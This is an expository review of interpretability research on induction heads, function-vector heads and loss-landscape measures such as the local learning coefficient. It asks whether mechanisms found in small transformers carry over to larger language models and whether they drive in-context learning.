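If a small and a large model have similar circuits for a task, it is tempting to conclude that they solve it in the same way. The circuits may also match for less interesting reasons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked how specific circuits are to a task, using six tasks and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. (This is a different Li from the one who studied Pythia.)

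They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the components that appeared in at least half of them. With the method Tigges and colleagues used, these shared components typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one prompt, so the circuits were very consistent within a task. But removing the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

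The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, but when Li and Subramani used two discovery methods on the same task, the overlap was only 0.23. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. A high overlap between two checkpoints or tasks may mean only that the same method found the same general-purpose components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Researchers therefore have to choose between components that are not specific enough to a task and neurons that vary too much between prompts.

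This is less of a problem for studies that consider only attention heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model than the one in which researchers first described it. They compared it with the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. Of the 32 especially important heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both.

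That overlap could reflect general-purpose heads, although an earlier circuit for comparing years had almost no heads in common with the "Mary" circuit. An intervention provides better evidence. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active on the colour task but gave no useful signal, so they adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the "Mary" circuit. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the "Mary" circuit. The overlap alone couldn't have predicted this result, because it doesn't show what each head does for the others.

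By this standard, the best evidence that the two-layer mechanism carries over to larger models comes from experiments that changed the previous-token heads in Pythia and Llama. The K-composition account predicts which head should matter and what should happen when that head loses its directional information, and both predictions held in a model with eight billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues also measured the links between heads with known functions in Pythia's stable "Mary" circuit, so their evidence goes beyond a matching list of components. But both results concern simple tasks, and Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of solutions.

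The evidence for the order of development is weaker, though the order makes sense given how the circuits work. An induction head can't use a previous-token head's output until that output exists, and a circuit that uses induction to find repeated names can't work fully until the induction heads do. The timing is more likely than the order to depend on the training run. Pythia models of different sizes share their data, batch size and context length, so comparing them doesn't test whether the timing would hold under other conditions.

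A researcher who wants to study induction in a larger model can therefore use a small one to decide which functions to look for and roughly in what order. They have to find the particular heads again in each model, and often at each checkpoint. If they identified the induction heads at 10 billion tokens and removed those same heads at the end of training, a small effect would not show that the model no longer uses induction.

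## Can new internal structure be detected without knowing what to look for?

The studies of open models mostly searched for kinds of heads that researchers had already described. This leaves a gap in the continuity argument, in which the lack of any measured change between small and large models is evidence that no other mechanism takes over. A prefix-matching score can only show induction, so a 40-layer model could have hundreds of heads that use context in some other way without any change in its graph of prefix-matching scores.

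One measurement in the 2022 study, the map of per-token losses, requires no assumptions about the mechanism, but it tracks a model's predictions rather than the components that produce them. Other researchers have since looked for signs of internal change without first specifying a circuit.

### How degenerate is the loss landscape?

The loss can be pictured as a landscape where each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Around any location, some small changes to the weights raise the loss and others make no difference. The landscape is "degenerate" where many changes make no difference. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures this degeneracy.

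Let *w*₀ be a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(*ε*) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most *ε* higher. As *ε* shrinks, V(*ε*) shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*, and the exponent *λ* is the LLC. (The exact formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Three landscapes with only two weights show how it behaves:

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss up to *ε* | Volume proportional to | LLC |
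|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | A disc of radius √*ε* | *ε* | 1 |
| *w*₁² (*w*₂ has no effect) | A strip of width 2√*ε* | √*ε* | ½ |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | A rounded square of width 2*ε*^¼ | √*ε* | ½ |

The steepness of the loss doesn't affect the LLC. If the loss is 100*w*₁² + *w*₂², the disc becomes a narrow ellipse, but its area still shrinks in proportion to *ε*. If *d* weights all behave like those in the first row, the LLC is *d*/2. The LLC therefore works somewhat like a count of the weights a model actually uses, and a higher LLC means a more complex model.

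Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Researchers instead estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = *nβ* · [average of ℓₙ(*w*) − ℓₙ(*w*₀)]

Here ℓₙ(*w*₀) is the loss on *n* texts with the current weights. The average is over disturbed weights *w*, sampled with a probability proportional to

exp(−*nβ* · ℓₙ(*w*) − (*γ*/2) · ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²)

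The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and the second favours weights close to *w*₀. *β* (the "inverse temperature") and *γ* set their respective strengths. If the landscape is degenerate, the sampler easily finds other weights with a low loss, and the estimate is low.

If the loss rises as *a* · *w*² in one direction, the average rise is 1/(2*nβ*) for any *a*, as long as *γ* is small enough to ignore. The factor *nβ* rescales this to ½, the contribution of each weight in the first row of the table, while a weight with no effect on the loss contributes zero.

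### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of the small language model described earlier, which has about three million parameters and two attention-only layers of eight heads each. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in the model during each stage.

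| Stage | Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and the in-context learning score improves |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change |

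The LLC curve thus separates the two halves of the induction circuit without testing for either. The boundaries are hard to see in this model's loss curve. But the LLC shows only *when* something changes, so Hoogland and colleagues used familiar tests, such as the prefix-matching score, to find out what had changed. If nobody had known about induction heads, the curve would have shown a change between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and researchers would still have had to work out what it was.

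In stage 2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same directions of the residual stream. The LLC curve doesn't show this as a separate event. The researchers found it by identifying the heads at a later point in training, then looking back at what they were doing in stage 2.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, this time with MLP layers, to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. After this model learned the task, its LLC fell over two long stages, while many weights in the final normalisation step went to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Standard measures of the landscape's curvature didn't show clear boundaries between the stages.

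The reason for expecting stages at all comes from Bayesian statistics. For a Bayesian learner, a region of the landscape becomes more probable as the following quantity gets smaller:

*n* · ℓₙ + *λ* · ln *n*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one and an LLC 10 higher. The lower loss favors the complex solution by 0.01*n*, and the higher LLC favors the simple one by 10 · ln *n*. Up to about 9,100 samples, the LLC term is larger and the learner settles on the simple solution. Beyond that, the loss term is larger and the learner switches to the complex one.

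Transformers aren't trained this way, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the theory as an analogy. It also doesn't fully fit their results. In the example, the learner moves to a solution with a higher LLC, but in stage 3 the model's LLC falls. By this measure, the model gets simpler while the previous-token heads, which form the first half of the circuit, develop. The researchers say that theories of how networks develop don't yet account for this.

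### One head at a time

A curve for the whole model can't show which component is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies the same estimator to individual heads of this model by perturbing one head's weights while keeping all other weights fixed.

The result is one curve per head over training. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' known functions. Previous-token heads, the current-token head, induction heads and heads that mainly memorise common phrases fell into separate groups. Heads with a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many phrases. Clustering could therefore suggest how many kinds of head a model has before anyone knows what they do, although researchers have shown this only in a model whose heads they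 already understood.

One can also change the text used to measure the loss. On ordinary text, the two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient. On computer code, one head's coefficient was much higher, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since removing that head did the most damage to repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. Prefix-matching scores would identify both as induction heads but would not show this difference.

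The same approach led to a circuit that nobody had described. It handles "multigrams", common sequences of usually three or four tokens that need not be next to each other. A single head can predict the simplest ones, but the researchers suspected that harder ones would need heads in both layers to cooperate, and that the first-layer heads would have to give up some of what they had memorised. They tested this in several steps:

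1. They measured every head on text distributed according to a one-layer transformer's predictions, which contains only patterns that one layer can learn. From stage 3, the coefficients of the first-layer phrase heads fell, as if those heads were forgetting simple multigrams.
2. They looked at a second-layer head that helps to close brackets, and disrupted only what it receives from the first-layer phrase heads. Later in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets. On brackets that weren't nested, it made little difference by the end.
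3. They measured K-composition between the phrase heads in the two layers. It rose during stage 4.

The multigram circuit is directly relevant to the objection that other heads may learn to work together at the same time as induction heads. In a small attention-only model, the circuit strengthens during the stage when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues had thought such a model left little room for alternatives to induction.

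The bracket circuit is unlikely to explain much of the model's in-context learning score, because ablations in similar models show that induction heads account for nearly all of it. The bracket experiment measured the loss on brackets, not the score. The circuit does show that prefix matching and the score can both fail to detect cooperation between layers, even in a model with only 16 heads.

The researchers had some idea what to look for, though. They already expected heads to start working together around stage 3 and chose the text to expose this. They used the coefficients to decide which heads to examine, then used ablation and K-composition to show that the heads worked together.

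### Which heads help with which tokens?

A more open-ended search starts from the tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured how each of the 16 heads in the same model affects the prediction of each token in its context. (This Wang also worked on the two LLC studies, but not on *How Transformers Get Rich*.) They call the measure a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(*φ*, ℓ_token − L)

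As with the LLC, the calculation uses random disturbances of the weights. *φ* is the change in the model's overall loss L when only one head's weights are disturbed, ℓ_token is the loss on one particular token, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the disturbances that raise the overall loss also make this token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. If they make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head seems to work against the prediction.

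Every token in its context then has 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers plotted the tokens on a flat map using UMAP, a method that places points with similar numbers near each other. At the end of training the map is long and thin because 95% of the variation lies along a single direction, from tokens that the heads generally support to tokens that they generally oppose. The differences between heads are in the remaining 5%.

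During stages 3 and 4, tokens that complete a repeated pair move away from the others towards one side of the map, which makes the growth of the induction circuit visible. The researchers hadn't expected spaces, line breaks and tabs to form a separate projection, which they call the "spacing fin" and link to counting space tokens. The maps of three other training runs with different random starts look much the same.

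The fin is a good example of a structure that researchers wouldn't have found with any existing test. It may partly be a product of the tokenizer, which has only 5,000 entries and often stores a space as a token of its own. Wang and colleagues say this explains some of the importance of spaces in their results. UMAP can also distort distances, so they base their claims on large features and check them against the original numbers. The map shows that the heads treat certain tokens alike, but researchers still have to work out how the heads process them.

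### Do heads give early warning in larger models?

Xu used a much cheaper measure on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. It needs no disturbed weights, only each head's output at the second "A" of the 2,000 "A B … A" sequences in Xu's induction test. These outputs form a matrix, and its singular values *σᵢ* show how the outputs are spread over different directions. The participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* · ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* = *σᵢ*² / Σ *σⱼ*²

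If all the outputs lie along one direction, the ratio is 1. If they are spread equally over four directions, it is 4. If one direction has 70% of the total and three others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. The name usually refers to a slightly different formula, 1/Σ *pᵢ*². A working induction head should have a high ratio because it has to pass on a different random token in each sequence.

Xu reports that for all ten heads in the three final induction circuits, the ratio is already elevated when the head first passes the induction test, or at an earlier checkpoint. The clearest example is the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B:

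| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Attention to "B", relative to other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu describes this as a 12-fold lead, because the ratio has jumped by the time the model has trained on 0.54 billion tokens, and the head doesn't pass the test until 6.3 billion. I don't think the jump can be an early stage of induction, because at 0.54 billion tokens the head gives "B" less attention than other positions, and the ratio then halves before induction appears. The head may have been passing on some other kind of varied information. The length of the lead also depends on the wide gap between checkpoints.

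In OLMo and OLMoE, at least one of each model's final heads already passes the test at the first public checkpoint. With no earlier checkpoint to show a lead, those heads meet only the weaker condition of having a high ratio at the same time.

The bigger difficulty is that Xu started from heads known to end up in the circuit. High ratios are also common among other heads, so a high ratio is not a useful warning. When Xu ranks all heads by how high their ratio was over training, attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers rank above the induction heads. Xu therefore treats the ratio as a sign of specialised computation in general and uses a separate test to identify the kind. The test sequences were also designed for induction, so a head that does something useful only on ordinary text might never stand out on them.

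Li asked the harder question of whether a head can be identified *before* it forms, and recorded the question before downloading any checkpoints, which makes it harder to explain away a failure afterwards. Li examined the matrix W_QK, which determines where a head attends, in Pythia 160M and 410M. In the finished models, the parts of this matrix that interact with the rotary position encoding have a distinctive pattern in previous-token heads. At step 512, halfway through their formation, the future previous-token heads ranked in the bottom 4% of their models on this measure, so choosing the highest-ranked heads would have picked the wrong ones. By step 1,000, the previous-token heads were in the top 10%.

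The two studies seem to disagree because they measure different things. Xu starts from the finished circuit and looks back at what its heads output, while Li tries to predict from the weights that direct attention. Their findings agree where they overlap. Xu finds that the participation ratio of previous-token heads rises at the same checkpoint as their attention to the previous token, not earlier. Neither study gives a way to identify the heads of a circuit before it forms.

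### Could these methods find a new mechanism in a large model?

One obstacle to using the LLC is the computing time needed to estimate it. For each checkpoint of the small language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps, and the full curve took about 200 hours on one GPU. With fewer chains, they cut this to about two hours per training run on a TPU, Google's type of AI chip. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, the faster version would take roughly 9,000 chip-hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. A large laboratory could manage that, but bigger models may also need longer chains.

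It is harder to know when to trust the estimate. The theory applies at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has usually not reached. If the sampler's steps are too large, the estimates explode, and if they are too small, the estimates don't settle. If *γ* is too low, the sampler drifts to a solution with lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier on. No one knows the true LLC of a transformer, so there is nothing to check the values against, although the researchers have reason to believe that the estimates at least rank heads correctly.

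The method can also produce false positives. The number of stages it finds depends on the spacing of checkpoints, how much one smooths the curve, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs of the small language model, but in three runs the last stage split further. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. The extra stages might be noise or a real change that nobody has identified, and we can't tell which from the LLC alone.

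The curve for the whole model can also miss changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages. The multigram circuit and the induction heads both develop in stage 4, and the curve does not distinguish them.

In these studies, the structures that nobody had described before, the multigram circuit and the spacing fin, both come from a two-layer model with three million parameters. Xu applied the participation ratio to a much larger model, OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters in total, but used it alongside tests for known kinds of heads rather than to find a new circuit.

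Running the single-head version of the LLC on models of increasing size would test continuity more fairly than another set of prefix-matching scores, because a group of heads with no counterpart in the small models could show up as a new cluster. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually, so a smooth curve wouldn't rule out new structure.

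## Do induction heads drive in-context learning in large models?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed induction heads to test whether these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, while induction heads matter more for the in-context learning score.

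### Where function vectors come from

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that works out a task from examples stores the task itself. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, many prompts that paired words with their opposites, and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average to the residual stream for a new word, with no examples in the prompt, the model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

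They then looked for the attention heads that supply this information:

1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

A head's score on one prompt is therefore

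score = P(correct, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct, with shuffled examples only)

For example, if the replacement raises the probability from 10% to 14%, the score is 0.04. The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are called function-vector heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest version of Llama 2.

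The table gives accuracy on six tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words into French. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector added | No examples | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
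| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continues a sentence that begins 'The word "x", means', it gives the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task the vector specifies.

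Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head might attend there too, but if it attends to "cold", it makes "cold" more likely, whereas a function-vector head passes on something closer to "give the opposite". Todd and colleagues also found that some function-vector heads don't show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens. Their experiments show that function vectors are enough to make a model perform a task, but they don't show which heads the model needs when its examples are intact.

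### Telling the two kinds of head apart

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and the smallest Llama 2. They gave each head a prefix-matching score for induction, measured on 50 random tokens repeated once, and a function-vector score from Todd and colleagues. They took the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and function-vector heads.

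In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The low overlap means little in the smallest models, where 2% of the heads is one out of 48 or about three out of 144. It means more in the three models with 1,024 heads, where each group has about 20.

Heads' induction and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on function-vector score. If few-shot accuracy falls when researchers remove the top induction heads, the cause could therefore be the loss of a few heads that also carry information about the task.

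Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by "exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept any head in the top 2% for induction.

### What each removal does

They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the result with removing random heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, none of which they had used to identify the function-vector heads. They measured the in-context learning score on 10,000 ordinary texts. With exclusion, the results were as follows:

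| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads does much more |
| In-context learning score | Below 160 million, neither kind matters clearly more than random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but their lead shrinks with size |

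When heads that score well on both measures were not excluded, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies attributed the effect of these overlapping heads to induction heads in general.

In one of those studies, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) removed heads and also blocked the specific attention patterns that induction uses. Blocking patterns is more precise than removing heads, but function-vector heads also attend to the answers in the examples, so blocking attention to those answers could disable both mechanisms.

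Yin and Steinhardt's comparison has its own imbalance. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks will tend to matter for another set. This could explain some of the gap between the two kinds of head, but not why removing induction heads from larger models does no more harm than removing random ones.

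Opposing effects might explain that. The induction score doesn't measure whether a head copies the token it attends to, so high-scoring heads could include "anti-copying" heads like those Olsson and colleagues found in their two largest models. If so, removing copying and anti-copying heads together could make induction look unimportant because their effects partly cancel.

A recent study of heads that respond to the examples' labels shows how large such cancellation can be. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The labels followed a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Some heads supported the correct label and others opposed it.

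In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats. Removing the opposing heads increased it by 0.29 nats, and removing both left it almost unchanged. So a small effect from removing a whole group of heads doesn't prove that the heads in it have little effect. However, Wang chose these heads differently from Yin and Steinhardt, and nobody has shown that induction heads cancel each other out in this way.

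### The 2022 claim was about loss

A defender of the 2022 account can reply that it was about the in-context learning score, not few-shot accuracy. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt largely agree. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of measure, and prefer to call the score a "token-loss difference".

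I think this reply is right about the score, but accepting it makes the 2022 hypothesis less interesting. The 2022 paper's pattern-matching head works on what is effectively a few-shot task. If induction heads mainly improve the prediction of repeated text, they explain much less of what people find remarkable about large models.

The score also misses some of what function-vector heads do. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) removed 9% of the heads from an ordinary three-billion-parameter model and measured how much the loss rose at each of 4,096 positions. They used the same kind of exclusion as Yin and Steinhardt. The harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions. Even so, function-vector heads still mattered more for later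 tokens.

An effect that is the same at every position cancels out of the score. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at the 50th token | Rise in loss at the 500th token | Fall in the in-context learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Induction heads look ten times as important as function-vector heads by the score, although removing the function-vector heads does more damage at both positions. The score leaves out any damage that is the same at both positions. Some of that damage may reflect worse use of context, since a model has already read 49 other tokens by the 50th, but it may also come from something unrelated to context.

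The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, few-shot performance improved while the in-context learning score fell, because loss decreased more on early tokens than on later ones. In the 2022 models, the score stayed flat.

### Copying induction heads into new layers

The ordinary model was the baseline for a study of two less common ways of building a transformer. In depth growth, training starts with a shallow model and adds layers by duplicating existing ones. Kapl and colleagues started with four layers and repeatedly copied the middle four until the model had 36. At eight layers, for example, they copied layers 2 to 5 to get the order

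0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

The copies start with identical weights and then train independently. In the other design, looping, the model applies the same block of eight layers twice in each pass, so the two uses always share weights. The ordinary, grown and looped models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

The researchers traced the grown model's strongest induction heads back through the duplications. The top 2% at the end of training were 12 heads, which came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of these four already had high prefix-matching scores before the first duplication, and 10 of the final 12 descended from them. Early duplications disrupted induction, but it recovered quickly with further training.

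Function-vector heads developed later. The top 12 came from eight original heads, and six of them came from just two of those eight. Duplication also spread function-vector heads through the model, but their origins were less concentrated.

In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the opposite was true for the in-context learning score. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. But when the researchers removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. In these two models, induction heads also became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens.

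How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on more than its size and training text. The grown and ordinary models have the same final architecture and were trained on the same data, yet they rely on these heads to different degrees. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

The few-shot test may also understate what induction heads do in every model tested. Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and during the answer, so the test did not remove anything the heads contributed while the model processed the examples.

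### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Induction heads might help few-shot learning develop during training, even if they do little for it in a finished model. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

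Many of the strongest function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The reverse never happened: the final induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout. Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations:

- **Induction is a stepping stone.** A head first learns to copy, which gives it a basis for the more complex mechanism, and later abandons copying because the new mechanism works better.
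- **The heads do both.** A function-vector head combines induction with something else. Its induction score falls only because it divides its attention among more uses.

They favour the first explanation, that induction is a stage in the development of function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy substantially, whereas it should have little effect if function-vector heads depended on also doing induction. However, some function-vector heads don't score highly on induction at any checkpoint, so a head can become one without passing through this stage.

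The order of events alone can't establish that induction heads help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. The Hapax experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close, and function-vector heads did form in a model with very little induction. Induction may still make them form sooner, or give the model a convenient set of heads to convert.

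Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are detected. If function-vector heads do form that late, something else must produce the early gains, and induction is an obvious candidate. But they may form earlier than their scores indicate. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps the model reach the right answer, so it will be low for any head while the model can barely do the tasks.

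### When copying can't give the answer

When researchers study how induction heads form in small networks, the answer is usually in the input. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies what forms when it isn't. The network receives four items with their labels, then a fifth item whose label it has to give. Each of three tasks assigns labels to the same 64 kinds of item in its own way. All four examples come from one task, and the fifth item isn't among them, so the network has to identify the task from the examples and recall the fifth item's label from training.

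The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. Its accuracy rises in three steps, and a different circuit forms at each:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 40% | Only the final item |
| 2 | About 75% | The final item and the examples' labels, but not which item each label belongs to |
| 3 | 100% | Each example's item and label together |

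In the first phase, the network can only pick at random among three possible labels for the item, so its accuracy is about one third.

The second phase is easiest to explain with two tasks. Suppose a cat has label 7 in the first task and label 12 in the second, and no two items share a label within a task. If label 12 appears in the examples beside a dog, the cat can't also have label 12 in the current task, so the answer must be 7. The network can use this trick without knowing that the label belongs to the dog. With *K* kinds of item and four examples, the chance that the wrong label appears is 4/(*K* − 1). The network guesses in the remaining cases, so its accuracy should be

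½ + 2/(*K* − 1)

This predicts 79% for 8 kinds of item, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the second circuit closely matched these figures.

In the third phase, the first layer joins each label to the item before it, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then uses the pairs from all the examples to identify the task, whereas an induction head would find one matching item and copy its label. Because the two circuits share this first step, a model that has learned to join neighbouring tokens for copying could reuse the result to identify tasks. This would be another way for induction to help few-shot learning, and it wouldn't require converting any induction heads. The experiment doesn't test this possibility, because copying never helps in it.

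The steps in accuracy became much less visible when Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads. One head stayed in the first circuit while the other moved on to the third. The second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly. Few-shot accuracy in a language model could likewise improve gradually even if the circuits behind it form suddenly.

The second circuit may also explain why large models can do well on few-shot tasks even when the labels in the examples are random. In the small network, accuracy with shuffled labels rose along with this circuit.

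The researchers looked for similar circuits in the language model GPT-2-XL by giving it two labelled film reviews and asking for the sentiment of a third. Labels attended to their reviews mainly in early layers, and the end of the prompt attended to the labels mainly in later layers. This pattern fits both their final circuit and induction, which uses the same two steps. The test doesn't distinguish inferring the task from copying, because a model could answer many of these prompts by copying one of the two labels.

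### Is abstract matching still induction?

Another defence of the 2022 account is that the "fuzzy" matching Olsson and colleagues proposed could cover many few-shot tasks. If function-vector heads are induction heads that match on something abstract, few-shot learning would still depend on induction.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B prompts with two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "cat dog cat", "pen cup pen", "sun box". The answer is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. The actual prompts use random tokens instead of words, and no two examples share a token, so copying from an earlier example would give the wrong answer. The model gets 95% right.

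Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction" heads at the third word of each example attend to the word it matches. They pass on that word's position in the example and little about which word it is.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction" heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete example. They read off the abstract role that belongs there, in this case "same as the first".
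3. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "sun".

The researchers found these heads by transferring outputs between prompts in which the same word plays different roles and checking whether the answer changed as the account predicts. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost every head had been removed.

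Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic score has a correlation of 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads.

Both correlations are slightly less decisive than they look. Most heads do neither job, so a few heads could do both strongly even if the correlation over all heads is weak. Some agreement between the two scores is also to be expected, because the researchers calculated the function-vector score on the same pattern tasks and both scores measure how changing a head's output affects the answer.

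Whether this is "the same mechanism" depends on what has to match. Stage 2 resembles induction as a general procedure, because the head finds a comparable place in the earlier text and uses what it finds there to predict what comes next. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar case, in which every example sum has an answer that is one too high. The model followed this false pattern 86% of the time. After the researchers removed six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time. The circuit is organised like an induction circuit, but it carries forward the operation "add one" instead of a token.

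On this task, different heads mostly do the literal copying and the abstract matching, which is evidence against the claim that the same heads do both. The 2022 evidence from large models also relies on the prefix-matching score, which barely picks out the symbolic heads. One can call both mechanisms induction, but then the sudden rise in prefix matching early in training is no longer evidence for the abstract kind.

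In some intermediate cases, ordinary induction heads do something more abstract with help from other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on sequences where the right continuation depends on which hidden set of rules applies. "Context matching" heads identify the rules from earlier tokens. Removing these heads made the models' predictions worse and made the induction heads attend to the right token less often.

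### How large are the models tested?

The controlled comparison by Yin and Steinhardt covers models with up to seven billion parameters, and the one by Kapl and colleagues covers models with up to three billion. The largest model in Anthropic's 2022 study had 13 billion.

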